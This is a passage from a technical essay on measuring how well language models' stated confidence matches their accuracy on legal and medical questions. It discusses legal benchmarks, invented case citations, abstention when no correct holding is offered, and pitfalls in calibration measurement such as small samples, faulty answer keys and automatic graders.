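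Rule-recall also involves free-text answers. An early version of the collection, described in *LegalBench* (2022), has 50 questions in which a model has to restate a rule, identify where the law codifies it, or list the factors it involves. An answer that names four of five factors is partly right, so the tester has to decide in advance whether to count it as correct.

An overall LegalBench score mostly measures how well a model reads documents. According to *Thomson* (2026), which evaluated models on LegalBench, 118 of the 162 tasks are about interpretation, and 86 tasks come from three sets of contract questions. Tasks that ask for a legal conclusion make up only 2,227 of the 89,485 questions, or 2.5%. If a model's confidence were 0.4 too high on all of those questions, they would add at most 0.01 to the overall ECE. A firm that wants a model for legal conclusions should therefore calculate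 the ECE for those tasks alone.

### Early results on court cases

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, tested language models' confidence on facts about American court cases. They drew 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts (the district courts, the courts of appeals and the Supreme Court) and asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 questions about them. All four models are now old.

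Dahl and colleagues could not get token probabilities for three of the four models, so they estimated confidence by sampling. They took the model's answer at a temperature of 0, where it gives its most likely response, then sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 1. Their confidence estimate was the share of those ten that agreed with the first answer. This is similar to self-consistency, which measures agreement with the most common answer instead.

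The table gives the ECE for some of the questions when the prompt included three worked examples, and for all the tasks together.

| Question | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided it? (Supreme Court cases) | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.009 |
| Which court decided it? (appeals court cases) | 0.345 | 0.355 | 0.161 | 0.452 |
| Who wrote the opinion? (Supreme Court) | 0.454 | 0.347 | 0.142 | 0.454 |
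| Did the court affirm or reverse? (Supreme Court) | 0.239 | 0.314 | 0.165 | 0.283 |
| Do these two cases agree? (Supreme Court) | 0.319 | 0.409 | 0.152 | 0.548 |
| In what year was it overruled? (Supreme Court) | 0.377 | 0.680 | 0.154 | 0.754 |
| All tasks pooled | 0.190 | 0.099 | 0.057 | 0.421 |

The near-perfect result in the first row is an artefact of including the citation in the question. Only Supreme Court cases appear in the series of volumes called the U.S. Reports, so the citation revealed the answer.

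All four models were overconfident overall. GPT-4 made the fewest factual errors but was less well calibrated than GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. Confidence here means agreement between samples, so GPT-4 must have repeated its wrong answers more consistently than those two models did.

Dahl and colleagues report that the calibration errors always ran towards overconfidence, but their figures contain an exception. When asked without worked examples whether district court cases existed, PaLM 2 was right 98% of the time, yet its ECE was 0.183. When 98% of answers are right, overconfidence can contribute at most 0.02 to the ECE, so the rest must come from underconfidence.

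They also conclude that calibration was worse for lower courts, but several of GPT-4's results show the opposite. When asked who wrote the opinion, GPT-4 was wrong for 80% of Supreme Court cases and 96% of appeals court cases, yet its ECE was 0.454 for the Supreme Court and 0.357 for the appeals courts. Its answers probably varied more when the case was obscure, which a useful confidence score should reflect, but an ECE of 0.357 is still far too high to rely on.

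A test that asks whether a case exists can make a model look better calibrated than it is if every case is real. In the main test by Dahl and colleagues, which used only real cases, GPT-3.5 said yes to nearly all the Supreme Court cases and had an ECE of 0.008. But when they gave it invented cases, it said that 66% of the Supreme Court cases and 97% of the district court cases were real. A test therefore needs both real and invented cases, and the invented ones should have ordinary names. One name they used, SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong, would be easy to spot as invented.

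Rescaling the scores afterwards lowered GPT-4's pooled ECE from 0.190 to 0.033 and Llama 2's from 0.421 to 0.035. Llama 2's improvement is of little practical use because all its rescaled scores were below 0.3. A firm that reviews answers scoring below 0.5 would have to check every answer from Llama 2.

No database had answers for the hardest tasks, such as stating a case's central holding, so Dahl and colleagues asked the model twice and counted an error when the two answers contradicted each other. This method misses mistakes that the model makes both times, and they did not calculate an ECE for these tasks. Later researchers checked 300 of the holdings by hand and could confirm only 42 as free of hallucination. A test of confidence on holdings therefore needs a budget for lawyers to read the cases.

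### Invented citations in newer models

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) measured whether newer models invent fewer cases. The researchers gave the same 92 prompts asking for legal documents to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They then checked more than 8,000 citations.

About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. If errors were independent, a document with ten citations would have a 12% chance of containing at least one false citation at GPT-4o's rate and a 49% chance at GPT-5.1's. The count covers only cases that do not exist or whose name does not match the citation, so the share of citations with some defect is larger.

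The newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less famous. Some of the rise may reflect this more ambitious drafting, but someone still has to check the citations. Liu and colleagues did not measure confidence, but their results show that base accuracy on citations does not reliably improve with each new model, so a firm should repeat its confidence test after every upgrade.

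They also show how a tester can get the answer key wrong. CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions, does not contain every case, and a lookup there failed to find 132 of the test's correct citations. When used as citation checkers, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of these as false and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A tester who marks every missing case as invented will make the same mistake, and a model with sound confidence in obscure cases will look overconfident. Commercial databases such as Westlaw have better coverage but can be expensive.

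A language model is not yet a good substitute for a human marker. GPT-5, with access to search tools, found 84% of the errors that Liu and colleagues planted in extracts from briefs, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were real errors. Claude Code, a coding assistant running the model Opus 4.8, was right about 76% of the passages it flagged but found only 63% of the errors. Half of the extracts contained a planted error. A careful lawyer's brief would contain fewer errors, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

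### When the right authority is missing

A lawyer searching for a case to support an argument may find that no suitable case exists. Demir used CaseHOLD, a set of questions built from American court opinions, to test whether models detect when this happens.

When a court cites a case, it often adds a short summary of the holding in brackets. CaseHOLD removes that summary from a passage, and the model must pick it out from four similarly worded summaries of other cases. The correct answer is therefore documented, but it is the later court's description of the case, which may differ from how the original judges would have described it.

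Demir added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings is correct. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from elsewhere, so that "none" became the right answer. The replacements were about as similar to the missing holding as CaseHOLD's ordinary wrong options are.

He compared four decision models, which return a probability for each option, with six text-generating models. In the table, a wrong pick means choosing a holding when none was correct, and an unnecessary abstention means choosing "none" when the correct holding was among the options.

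| Model | Type | Accuracy, original questions | Wrong picks | Unnecessary abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Text | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Text | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
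| Mistral Small | Text | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Text | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Text | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Text | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Accuracy on the original questions doesn't reliably predict how cautious a model is. Gemini and pplx-decider were equally accurate when the right holding was present, but pplx-decider made far more wrong picks when the right holding was missing. Jev made the fewest wrong picks and recognised that the holding was missing in 70% of those questions, close to the 66% that Du and colleagues found in medicine. The trade-off was that Jev rejected the correct holding, or failed to identify it, in about a quarter of the questions that had one.

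Jev is cautious, but pplx-decider is better at telling the two kinds of question apart. When the probability that each model gives to "none" is used as the score, the AUROC is 0.89 for pplx-decider and 0.78 for Jev. By default, pplx-decider chooses "none" too rarely, and it recognised 43.5% of the missing holdings. Lowering the cut-off for "none" raised this to 57.7%, while unnecessary abstentions rose only from 1.8% to 4.2%. A tester with access to the probabilities should therefore try several cut-offs before rejecting a model.

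In the main study, the text-generating models gave answers without confidence scores. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, Demir also asked GPT-6 Luna for its confidence. On questions where none of the options was correct, the model still picked a holding 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. If only answers with confidence below 0.9 were reviewed, a wrong pick with that average confidence would narrowly miss review. GPT-6 Luna's ECE was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same questions.

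The stated confidence scores were much too high, but they apparently carried some information about which answers were wrong. When Demir treated every answer with a score below 0.90 as an abstention, wrong picks fell to about the same level as when he used a decision model to veto answers. He notes that finding a cut-off that works requires questions with known answers.

#### Accepting an answer only when two models agree

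Demir also tested a rule that accepts Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider gives the same one and sends the rest to a person. On 3,720 questions, this cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% but raised unnecessary reviews from 3.0% to 12.7%. The share of correct outcomes hardly changed, and the second model added about 1% to the cost.

Whether the rule is worth using depends on $k$, the penalty for a wrong citation relative to the penalty for an unnecessary review. The rule prevents 9.0 wrong citations per 100 questions and adds 9.7 unnecessary reviews, so it lowers the total penalty when $k$ is above about 1.1. With $k = 10$, the total penalty per 100 questions falls from 187 to about 107. Other policies had even lower penalties at $k = 10$, but most of them sent more than half of the questions to a person.

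A firm that planned its staffing around the 12.7% figure would underestimate the workload, because that figure leaves out questions that need a person because the right holding really is missing. With those included, the rule would leave roughly 35% to 44% of the questions for a person. That share would be smaller in a practice where the right authority is missing less often than in Demir's test.

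The rule works only because the two models make different mistakes. Two versions of the same model might make mostly the same mistakes, so a firm should measure how often its two chosen models are both wrong on the same question.

#### Had the models seen the cases before?

CaseHOLD uses published opinions from before 2021, so models may have been trained on them. To check how much this matters, Demir took 406 of the original questions and changed the passages in three ways. The table gives accuracy for three of the ten models, compared with 20% for random guessing.

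| Version of the question | Gemini 3.8 Flash | pplx-decider | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.7% | 90.1% | 70.7% |
| Invented case names and citations | 85.5% | 89.4% | 67.5% |
| Citation of the case removed | 83.5% | 87.7% | 68.2% |
| Only the citation, without the passage | 74.4% | 71.2% | 34.7% |

The last row shows that the stronger models could often pick the holding from the citation alone, so they had learned a great deal of American case law. But they lost little accuracy when the names were false, so they did not depend on recognising the case. Demir acknowledges that the passages may still have been in their training data. The check also measured only accuracy. A model might be equally accurate on familiar and unfamiliar cases but more confident about the familiar ones, so a firm that copies the design should also compare confidence across the versions.

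#### A local model, and the limits of the test

Many firms can't send client documents to an outside service, so Demir trained Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a firm's own hardware, on 10,000 CaseHOLD questions. Training it to copy Jev's probabilities lowered its ECE from 0.504 to 0.025, and training it on the correct answers instead lowered it to 0.023. Calibration was almost the same, but the first version was 64% accurate and the second 75%. The first version had also picked up Jev's tendency to abstain too often. Both versions were tested on the same kind of question they were trained on, so the results don't show how the model would behave on a contract or a statute.

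The study covers one task, in English, from one country, with one prompt for each type of model. The text-generating models used their lowest reasoning setting where they had one. The test does not cover other ways a case can lack authority, such as being overruled by a later court or coming from the wrong jurisdiction. A replacement holding may also occasionally state the same rule as the one it replaced, so picking it is not much of a mistake. A firm that builds a similar test should have a lawyer read a sample of the wrong picks.

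### Contracts and repeated answers

Contract review is a common use of legal AI and often requires many judgments about a single document. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ContractNLI, using 123 contracts and 17 statements for each. Accuracy ranged from 74% to 83%. They repeated questions enough times to show how far a user can trust agreement between answers, though they did not ask the models for confidence scores.

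They chose one statement from each of 93 contracts and asked four models about it twelve times. The contract stayed the same, but the layout of the request varied. Some requests included only that statement, while others included all 17 and required a label for one or all of them. The table shows how often all twelve answers were the same and how often those unanimous answers were right.

| Model | Unanimous, out of 93 | Right when unanimous |
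|---|---|---|
| Jev | 84 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77 | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 | 92% |

Self-consistency would give all of these answers a confidence of 1, although 8% to 20% of them were wrong. Jev gave unanimous answers most often, but its unanimous answers were the least accurate. Only Sonnet's were accurate enough to meet a review threshold of 0.9, and even that is uncertain, because their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 84% to 96%.

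Varying the layout of a request may make agreement among a model's answers a better sign that they are right. On another 30 contracts, Zhang and colleagues compared twelve identical requests with twelve varied ones. With identical requests, Sonnet's answers were unanimous on 29 of the 30 questions, and 24 of those were right. With varied layouts, they were unanimous on only 23, but 22 were right. The other three models showed no such gain, and 30 questions are too few to establish whether varying the layout helps. It can also cost more. For GPT-5.6 Terra, three varied requests cost about 2.3 times as much as three identical ones, because some of them asked for all 17 labels.

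Many of the repeated errors were on statements that the contract did not mention. Jev got 92% of the contradicted statements right but only 60% of the unmentioned ones. Of its 17 unanimous errors, 13 were on unmentioned statements, which it usually labeled as contradicted. Sonnet had the opposite pattern, with 66% right for contradicted statements and 85% for unmentioned ones. These groups are small, especially the contradicted statements, of which there were only 13. Still, a firm that mostly wants to find missing clauses might prefer a different model from a firm that looks for forbidden terms, and it should report calibration separately for each label.

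### Predicting judgments and reading disputed text

A model's confidence can be tested by asking it to predict court decisions, because each prediction can be checked against the actual result. Dahl and colleagues tested memory when they asked whether the Supreme Court had affirmed or reversed a lower court. A test of prediction needs cases decided after the model's training data ends, and if the model can search the web, it must not be able to find the outcome. The facts should also come from documents filed before the judgment, because a judge's own account of them often contains clues to the result.

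Even a well-calibrated prediction may not apply to a new client. Most disputes settle, so decided cases are not a random sample of the disputes people bring to a lawyer. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), a paper on judgment prediction, describes conformal prediction, a method that turns any score into prediction sets like those Testoni and Calixto built for medicine. The method guarantees how often the sets include the true outcome, but only if the new cases are exchangeable with the old ones, which means roughly that they could have come from the same pool in any order. A new statute or a change of judges can break that condition without visibly changing the scores.

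Chatbots' confidence may be less reliable on newer law. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) compared several chatbots' legal conclusions with the confidence ratings they gave, from 1 to 10. Accuracy fell on cases under modern statutes, but average confidence stayed high, from 8.8 for Perplexity to 9.4 for ChatGPT, which was running GPT-5.2. Meta AI was wrong with a confidence of at least 9 in 31.7% of all cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%.

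These percentages give confident errors as a share of all cases, not as a share of confident answers. Suppose a model gives 20 of 100 answers a confidence of at least 9, and half of those 20 are wrong. It would score 10% on this measure, but a lawyer who relied on its confident answers would be misled half the time. A test report should give both figures.

A model's error rate can vary by jurisdiction even within one country. Dahl and colleagues found that models made the fewest errors about appeals courts in influential regions such as New York and California, and generally more about courts in the middle of the country. The District of Columbia's court was an exception, with the most errors despite its importance. A test on New York cases may therefore not reflect how a model performs on a Kansas firm's cases.

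There is much less evidence for other countries, since Dahl, Liu, Demir and their colleagues all tested American law. A confidence score that works on American cases might fail in France, where legal codes carry more weight than earlier judgments. The work needed to build a test also varies by country. Liu and colleagues note that Canada has a single free database, CanLII, with generally complete coverage of cases since 2001, so a Canadian tester can check most citations to cases from those years with a simple search.

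A tester can test the effect of jurisdiction by collecting questions whose answers differ between two places, such as the time limit for a contract claim in England and Scotland. The tester asks each question once naming England, once naming Scotland and once naming neither. The model's answer should change with the country, and when the question names no country, the model should ask which one applies or give a lower confidence. If it gives the English limit at 0.95 confidence every time, its confidence does not reflect the most important uncertainty in the question, which is which country's law applies.

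A question can also contain a false assumption. Dahl and colleagues asked the models in what year certain Supreme Court cases had been overruled, although none of them had been. GPT-4 accepted the false premise for 53% of the cases and GPT-3.5 for 82%. People without legal training are the most likely to ask questions like this, so a test for a public service should include some.

For disputed text, a tester can check a model's confidence without knowing the right answer. Suppose a lease has an unclear break clause. The tester asks in one conversation whether the clause lets the tenant leave early, and in another whether it prevents the tenant from leaving early. If the model gives a probability of 0.8 that the clause lets the tenant leave and 0.7 that it prevents this, at least one of them must be wrong, because they should add up to 1. Probabilities that do add up to 1 may still be wrong,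 but a model that often fails this check should not be used to give probabilities for disputed clauses.

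## Checking whether the measurement can be trusted

The expected calibration error (ECE) calculated from a model's answers to medical or legal questions can make the model look better or worse calibrated than it is. A short test or a faulty answer key gives even a perfectly calibrated model a high ECE. The ECE can also be low for a badly calibrated model whose confidence is too high for some patients or clients and too low for others.

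### Small samples and the choice of bins

The ECE ignores the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so gaps that arise by chance add up instead of cancelling out. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it gives a confidence of 0.8. In a bin of ten such answers, it may get seven or nine right by chance, and either result counts as a gap of 0.1.

In a bin of $n$ answers with accuracy $p$, the measured accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The average absolute gap is about 0.8 times that (for a normal distribution, $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times). If $N$ questions fill $B$ bins equally, $n$ is $N/B$, and a perfectly calibrated model has an average ECE of about

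$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,B}{N}}$$

Testoni and Calixto's medical test had 145 questions for each common specialty. With ten bins and accuracy near 0.8 in each bin, the formula gives 0.8 × √(0.16 × 10/145), or about 0.08. For MetaMedQA's 1,373 questions, it gives about 0.03. The table shows the same calculation for other test sizes.

| Questions | 5 bins | 10 bins | 15 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
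| 500 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 1,373 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A tester who compares 10,000 trivia questions with 145 medical ones could therefore find an ECE of 0.01 for trivia and 0.08 for medicine, and conclude that the model's confidence is less reliable in medicine, when the only difference is the number of questions. The tester can avoid this mistake by comparing the medical questions with random sets of 145 trivia questions. Individual results also vary around the averages in the table. With 145 questions in ten bins, about one in twenty perfectly calibrated models would have an ECE above 0.12.

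Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier. They drew a million samples of 200 answers each, and the ECE with 15 bins was consistently too high. A tester can run a similar simulation with the confidence scores from a real test. A program randomly marks each answer "right" or "wrong", using the model's confidence as the probability of "right", and then calculates the ECE for the whole set. Repeating this a thousand times shows the range of ECEs that perfect calibration would produce with these scores and bins. If the model's actual ECE lies inside that range, the test has not detected any miscalibration, though a larger test might.

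Using very few bins lowers the chance error but can hide real errors. Suppose a model is right 92% of the time at a confidence of 0.82 and 78% of the time at 0.88, with equal numbers of answers at each. One bin covering both would have an average confidence and an accuracy of 0.85, so its gap would be 0. Separate bins would each have a gap of 0.10.

Roelofs and colleagues found that bins holding equal numbers of answers gave better estimates than bins of equal width. They also propose adding bins one at a time for as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. Choosing a recalibration method by this version of the ECE gave the best one for seven of ten image classifiers, compared with three for the usual version. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive the number of bins that minimises their bound on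 the bias. *V-ECE* (2026) instead learns the relation between confidence and accuracy on some of the questions and measures the error on the rest. With this method, a poor fit makes the estimate too low instead of too high, so a low value from a small test is weak evidence of good calibration.

Equal bins are often impossible with stated confidence, because models round their scores. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the confidence scores from six ordinary chat models were multiples of 0.05, compared with 61% from five reasoning models. The simplest approach is to give each common value its own bin. Otherwise the result may depend on whether the software puts a score of exactly 0.9 in the bin below or above.

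### Claims about rare errors

A vendor may claim that fewer than 1% of the answers above a review threshold are wrong. If the real rate were 1%, the chance of 300 right answers in a row would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.049. About 300 answers above the threshold without an error therefore support the claim at the usual 95% confidence level. One error raises the required sample to about 475 answers, and two raise it to about 630.

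Only answers that pass the threshold count toward the 300, so a test needs 1,500 questions if one answer in five passes. The tester should also fix the threshold and the number of questions beforehand, because anyone who keeps testing until they get 300 answers without an error will eventually succeed. Even a model with a real error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of giving 300 answers without an error, so a firm that expects to make this claim should plan a larger test.

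It also needs a nearly perfect answer key. If the key is wrong for 3% of the questions, even a model that makes no mistakes has only about one chance in 10,000 of matching it on 300 questions in a row.

### Wrong answer keys

Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly and its stated confidence is 95%, but the answer key is wrong for 6% of the questions. The model's answers then match the key on about 0.95 × 0.94, or 89%, of the questions, so its confidence looks 6 percentage points too high even though it is accurate.

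In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), at least three American physicians reviewed each question in MedQA, a set of American medical licensing questions that many medical tests use. When all three members of a panel had to agree on a fault, 3.8% of the questions lacked information such as a figure, 2.9% probably had a wrong answer key and 0.7% had more than one defensible answer. When a majority was enough, the faulty share rose to as much as 20.9%. Google's Med-Gemini model scored 91.1% on the whole set, 91.8% without the questions that all three reviewers faulted and 92.9% without those that a majority faulted. Removing faulty questions raised its accuracy by at most about two points, probably because a question with a missing figure can often still lead to the expected answer.

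Faulty questions can be much more common in one subject than another. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) reports experts' checks of 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, the collection of exam questions on which Yang and colleagues tested their probes. It estimates that 6.5% of all MMLU questions are faulty. The table gives its results for some medical and legal subjects.

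| MMLU subject | Faulty questions, out of 100 | Wrong key | Several right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional medicine | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clinical knowledge | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| College medicine | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Virology | 57 | 33 | 4 |
| International law | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Professional law | 18 | 2 | 11 |

In virology, GPT-4 Turbo matched the answer key on 60% of all questions but on 93% of the questions without errors, so an average confidence of 0.93 would have looked 0.33 too high. The professional law questions assume American law without always stating the jurisdiction, and many have several right answers. If a model is right 95% of the time in both professional law and professional medicine, but picks the marked answer only half the time when two are right, it would match the key on about 88% of the law questions and nearly 95% of the medical ones. That seven-point gap would come entirely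 from the questions.

A physician who reviewed common medical question sets for *Medmarks* (2026) found a MedQA question that refers to "the summary above" but includes no summary. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) describes a speech pathology question whose answer key names the wrong cranial nerve for chewing. One faulty key is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the suspicion that faulty keys explain why all ten models Testoni and Calixto tested scored close to chance in speech pathology.

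Using a language model to produce the answer key introduces further errors. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) re-examined a set of clinical calculations whose key GPT-4 had helped to create. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently mistaken a patient's albumin value for haemoglobin. In another, the code counted part of a coma score twice. Some questions had no valid answer, and the paper suggests keeping these with "not available" as the new key, so that they test whether a model abstains.

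Old answer keys can cause the opposite error, making unreliable confidence look reliable. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) collected 512 medical questions whose answers had changed as new evidence appeared, and found that eight models did better on the older answers. If the key is also out of date, a model that confidently repeats superseded advice will be marked correct. Medical keys therefore need dates, as legal ones do.

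Checking every key is expensive, but the faulty keys are concentrated among the model's apparent errors. In the example with 6% wrong keys, about 5.7 of every 100 answers are right but marked wrong, while only 5 are actually wrong. An expert who rereads every high-confidence answer that the key rejects will find most of the harmful faults. The expert should also reread a random sample of accepted answers, without knowing which answers were accepted and which rejected, because correcting only the rejected ones can raise the model's score but never lower it. A key can also be suspect when many models agree on an answer it rejects. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) ran twelve models on 3,076 medical questions. All twelve missed 3.5% of the questions, and the researchers flagged those on which at least eight models had chosen the same rejected answer.

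### Experts who disagree

Correcting an answer key assumes that experts agree on the right answer. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), clinicians answered 319 MedQA questions, most of which GPT-4 had answered incorrectly. Each clinician agreed with the key on only 51% to 59% of the questions, and on 97 questions neither of two clinicians gave the official answer. The questions may have been too hard, the key may have been wrong, or the clinicians may have followed British practice while the key followed American practice. These questions were deliberately difficult, so there should be less disagreement on ordinary ones.

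When experts disagree about the correct answer, the disagreement is usually settled by majority vote. But a confidence score that reflects how divided the experts were will then look too low. Raising the scores to fit the majority would lower the expected calibration error (ECE) but hide the disagreement from the patient's doctor.

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) argues that a model's confidence in a label should match the share of experts who would choose it. The tester replaces the 1 or 0 for each answer with the share of the panel that accepts it, so a confidence of 0.7 counts as accurate when seven experts in ten accept the answer. The paper's medical experiments used an estimate of how often dermatologists confuse different lesions instead of votes from a real panel, so they do not show how well the method works with a small panel of doctors.

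This target measures expert opinion, which can be wrong. If a biopsy has settled whether a skin lesion is malignant, the tester should use the biopsy result.

### Harder questions in the target domain

A model's confidence often changes less than its accuracy when questions get harder. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect in people, who are overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. If a test compares legal questions with easier trivia questions, the model's extra overconfidence on the legal questions may be due entirely to their difficulty.

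Michael and colleagues tested this in a preregistered study, publishing their plan before they collected the results. They built LifeEval, which gives a model a person's sex and current age, then asks it to predict the age at death and state the probability that the prediction is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the real probability. Every question covers the same topic, so changes in confidence can be traced to difficulty.

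On the same subject, the eleven models were overconfident in predictions within one year and underconfident in predictions within 20 years. Their average confidence was 34.2% for the one-year predictions, where the real probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year predictions, where the real probability was 92.0%.

The effect was much weaker in reasoning models. On a scale where 1 means confidence doesn't change with difficulty at all, the chat models averaged 0.73 and the reasoning models 0.17. Claude Haiku 3 scored almost exactly 1. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and predicting lifespans is unlike diagnosing patients, so a tester should measure the effect in the model being tested.

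Difficulty also varies widely within medicine. OpenAI's o1 got 96.0% on MedQA but 44.7% on a harder set of text questions in *MedXpertQA* (2025). The same questions also become harder in another format. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options, the average accuracy of the twelve models they tested fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

The tester can separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of subject by comparing legal questions with trivia questions that the model answers equally accurately. The figures below are invented for illustration.

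| Questions | Number | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trivia | 700 | 0.85 | 0.88 | +0.03 |
| Easy trivia | 500 | 0.95 | 0.92 | −0.03 |
| Hard trivia | 200 | 0.60 | 0.79 | +0.19 |
| Law | 200 | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 |

Law seems to add 0.17 of overconfidence when compared with all the trivia, but only 0.01 when compared with trivia of equal difficulty, which could easily be chance. If overconfidence on the hard trivia had instead been 0.05, most of the 0.17 would have come from something other than difficulty, such as the legal questions' subject or wording.

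The tester has to sort the trivia questions by difficulty without using the answers under test. Two good measures of difficulty are the share of other models that answer each question correctly and the same model's accuracy on separate attempts. Deleting right answers until the accuracies match would ruin the comparison. If a perfectly calibrated model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, deleting right answers until its accuracy falls to 0.6 creates a gap of 0.3 between its confidence and its accuracy.

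Matching explains why a score is too high, but it doesn't reduce the risk of relying on the model. If the firm's real questions are as hard as those in the test, its lawyers will still face the full gap of 0.20.

### Questions the model saw in training

Medical and legal test questions are often public, so a model may have learned the answers in training. It will then be right and confident on the test but may be confidently wrong about a new patient.

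Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs of this by showing models only the answer options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions. On average, the twelve models were 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct than on the rest, and this gap was 14.5 points when they had to answer without options.

Reconstruction does not prove that a model saw the question, since four distinctive options can reveal the topic. Some questions may also be easier both to answer and to reconstruct. Even if memory explained the whole difference, with a quarter of the questions familiar, a 7.4-point advantage on those questions would raise overall accuracy by less than 2 points, and a 14.5-point advantage would raise it by less than 4. The real effect could be larger, because models may also remember questions that they fail to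 reconstruct.

Gema and colleagues noticed another possible sign that models had memorised the answer key. A model should seldom match a wrong answer in the key unless it has memorised it, yet in professional law and formal logic some models matched the key on faulty questions at least as often as on sound ones. The evidence is weak for law because most of the faulty law questions had several right answers, so a model could match the key without having seen it.

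The best check is to write new questions after the model's training has ended, matching the public ones as closely as possible in subject and difficulty, and compare the gap between confidence and accuracy on the two sets. Demir compared only accuracy, using altered CaseHOLD passages.

### Automatic graders and missing answers

A computer can mark multiple-choice answers exactly, but free-text answers have to be judged, and researchers often use another language model to do this. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) used GPT-4o. Agreement between GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 and two people on 200 sampled judgments was 0.814 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The questions covered general knowledge and science, where answers are easier to mark than a treatment plan.

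In medicine, Nananukul and Kejriwal used Claude Sonnet 5 as the grader. An independent expert agreed with 49 of its 50 verdicts, but with such a small sample the real error rate could still be as high as about 11%. In a separate check on reconstructed questions, the grader rejected all 156 deliberately mismatched pairs. Those pairs were random, so they were easier to reject than a near miss such as G12D for G12C.

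Grading errors can distort calibration while leaving overall accuracy intact. Suppose a grader rejects a share $r$ of right answers and accepts a share $s$ of wrong ones. If the real accuracy is $a$, the measured accuracy is

$$m = a(1-r) + (1-a)s$$

With $r = 0.05$ and $s = 0.20$, a true accuracy of 80% still measures as 80%, but 95% measures as about 91%, and 50% measures as 57.5%. A perfectly calibrated model therefore looks overconfident when its confidence is high and underconfident when it is low.

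If a doctor or lawyer marks a sample, the tester can estimate $r$ and $s$ and recover the real accuracy as $a = (m - s)/(1 - r - s)$. The sample needs many wrong answers, and 50 answers from a model that is 80% accurate include only about ten. The correction also assumes that the grader makes mistakes equally often at all confidence levels. This assumption may fail if the grader and the tested model share the same misconceptions, so the most confident answers are worth checking separately.

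Human markers also need a clear rule. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) used clinicians' ratings of 540 answers and counted an answer as complete if it had no omissions or only mild ones. By that rule, 34% were incomplete. A stricter rule would lower the measured accuracy and make the same confidence scores look worse, so the tester should choose the rule before seeing the scores.

Some tests exclude replies before grading. Michael and colleagues left out answers that their software could not read, along with 54 that were hedged with words such as "maybe". They then kept only the questions that every model had answered usably, which left 86 of the 230 questions in one logic test. This made the comparison between models fair, but a clinic will receive the unreadable and hedged replies too. A test report should include the number of these replies and explain how the product handles them.

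### Averages that hide errors

Overconfidence in one group of questions and underconfidence in another can cancel out in the overall ECE, as in the earlier example of a test that mixes medical and legal questions. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires calibration to hold within each group of similar questions and answers.

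A test report can break results down by specialty, type of contract or jurisdiction, but smaller groups bring back the sampling problem. For a group of 145 questions, average confidence minus accuracy is a better measure than the ECE, because its sign shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident and chance does not push it upwards. With accuracy near 0.8, its margin of error is about ±0.065. Among twenty groups, about one will fall outside that margin by chance, so a tester should retest any such group on new questions before drawing conclusions.

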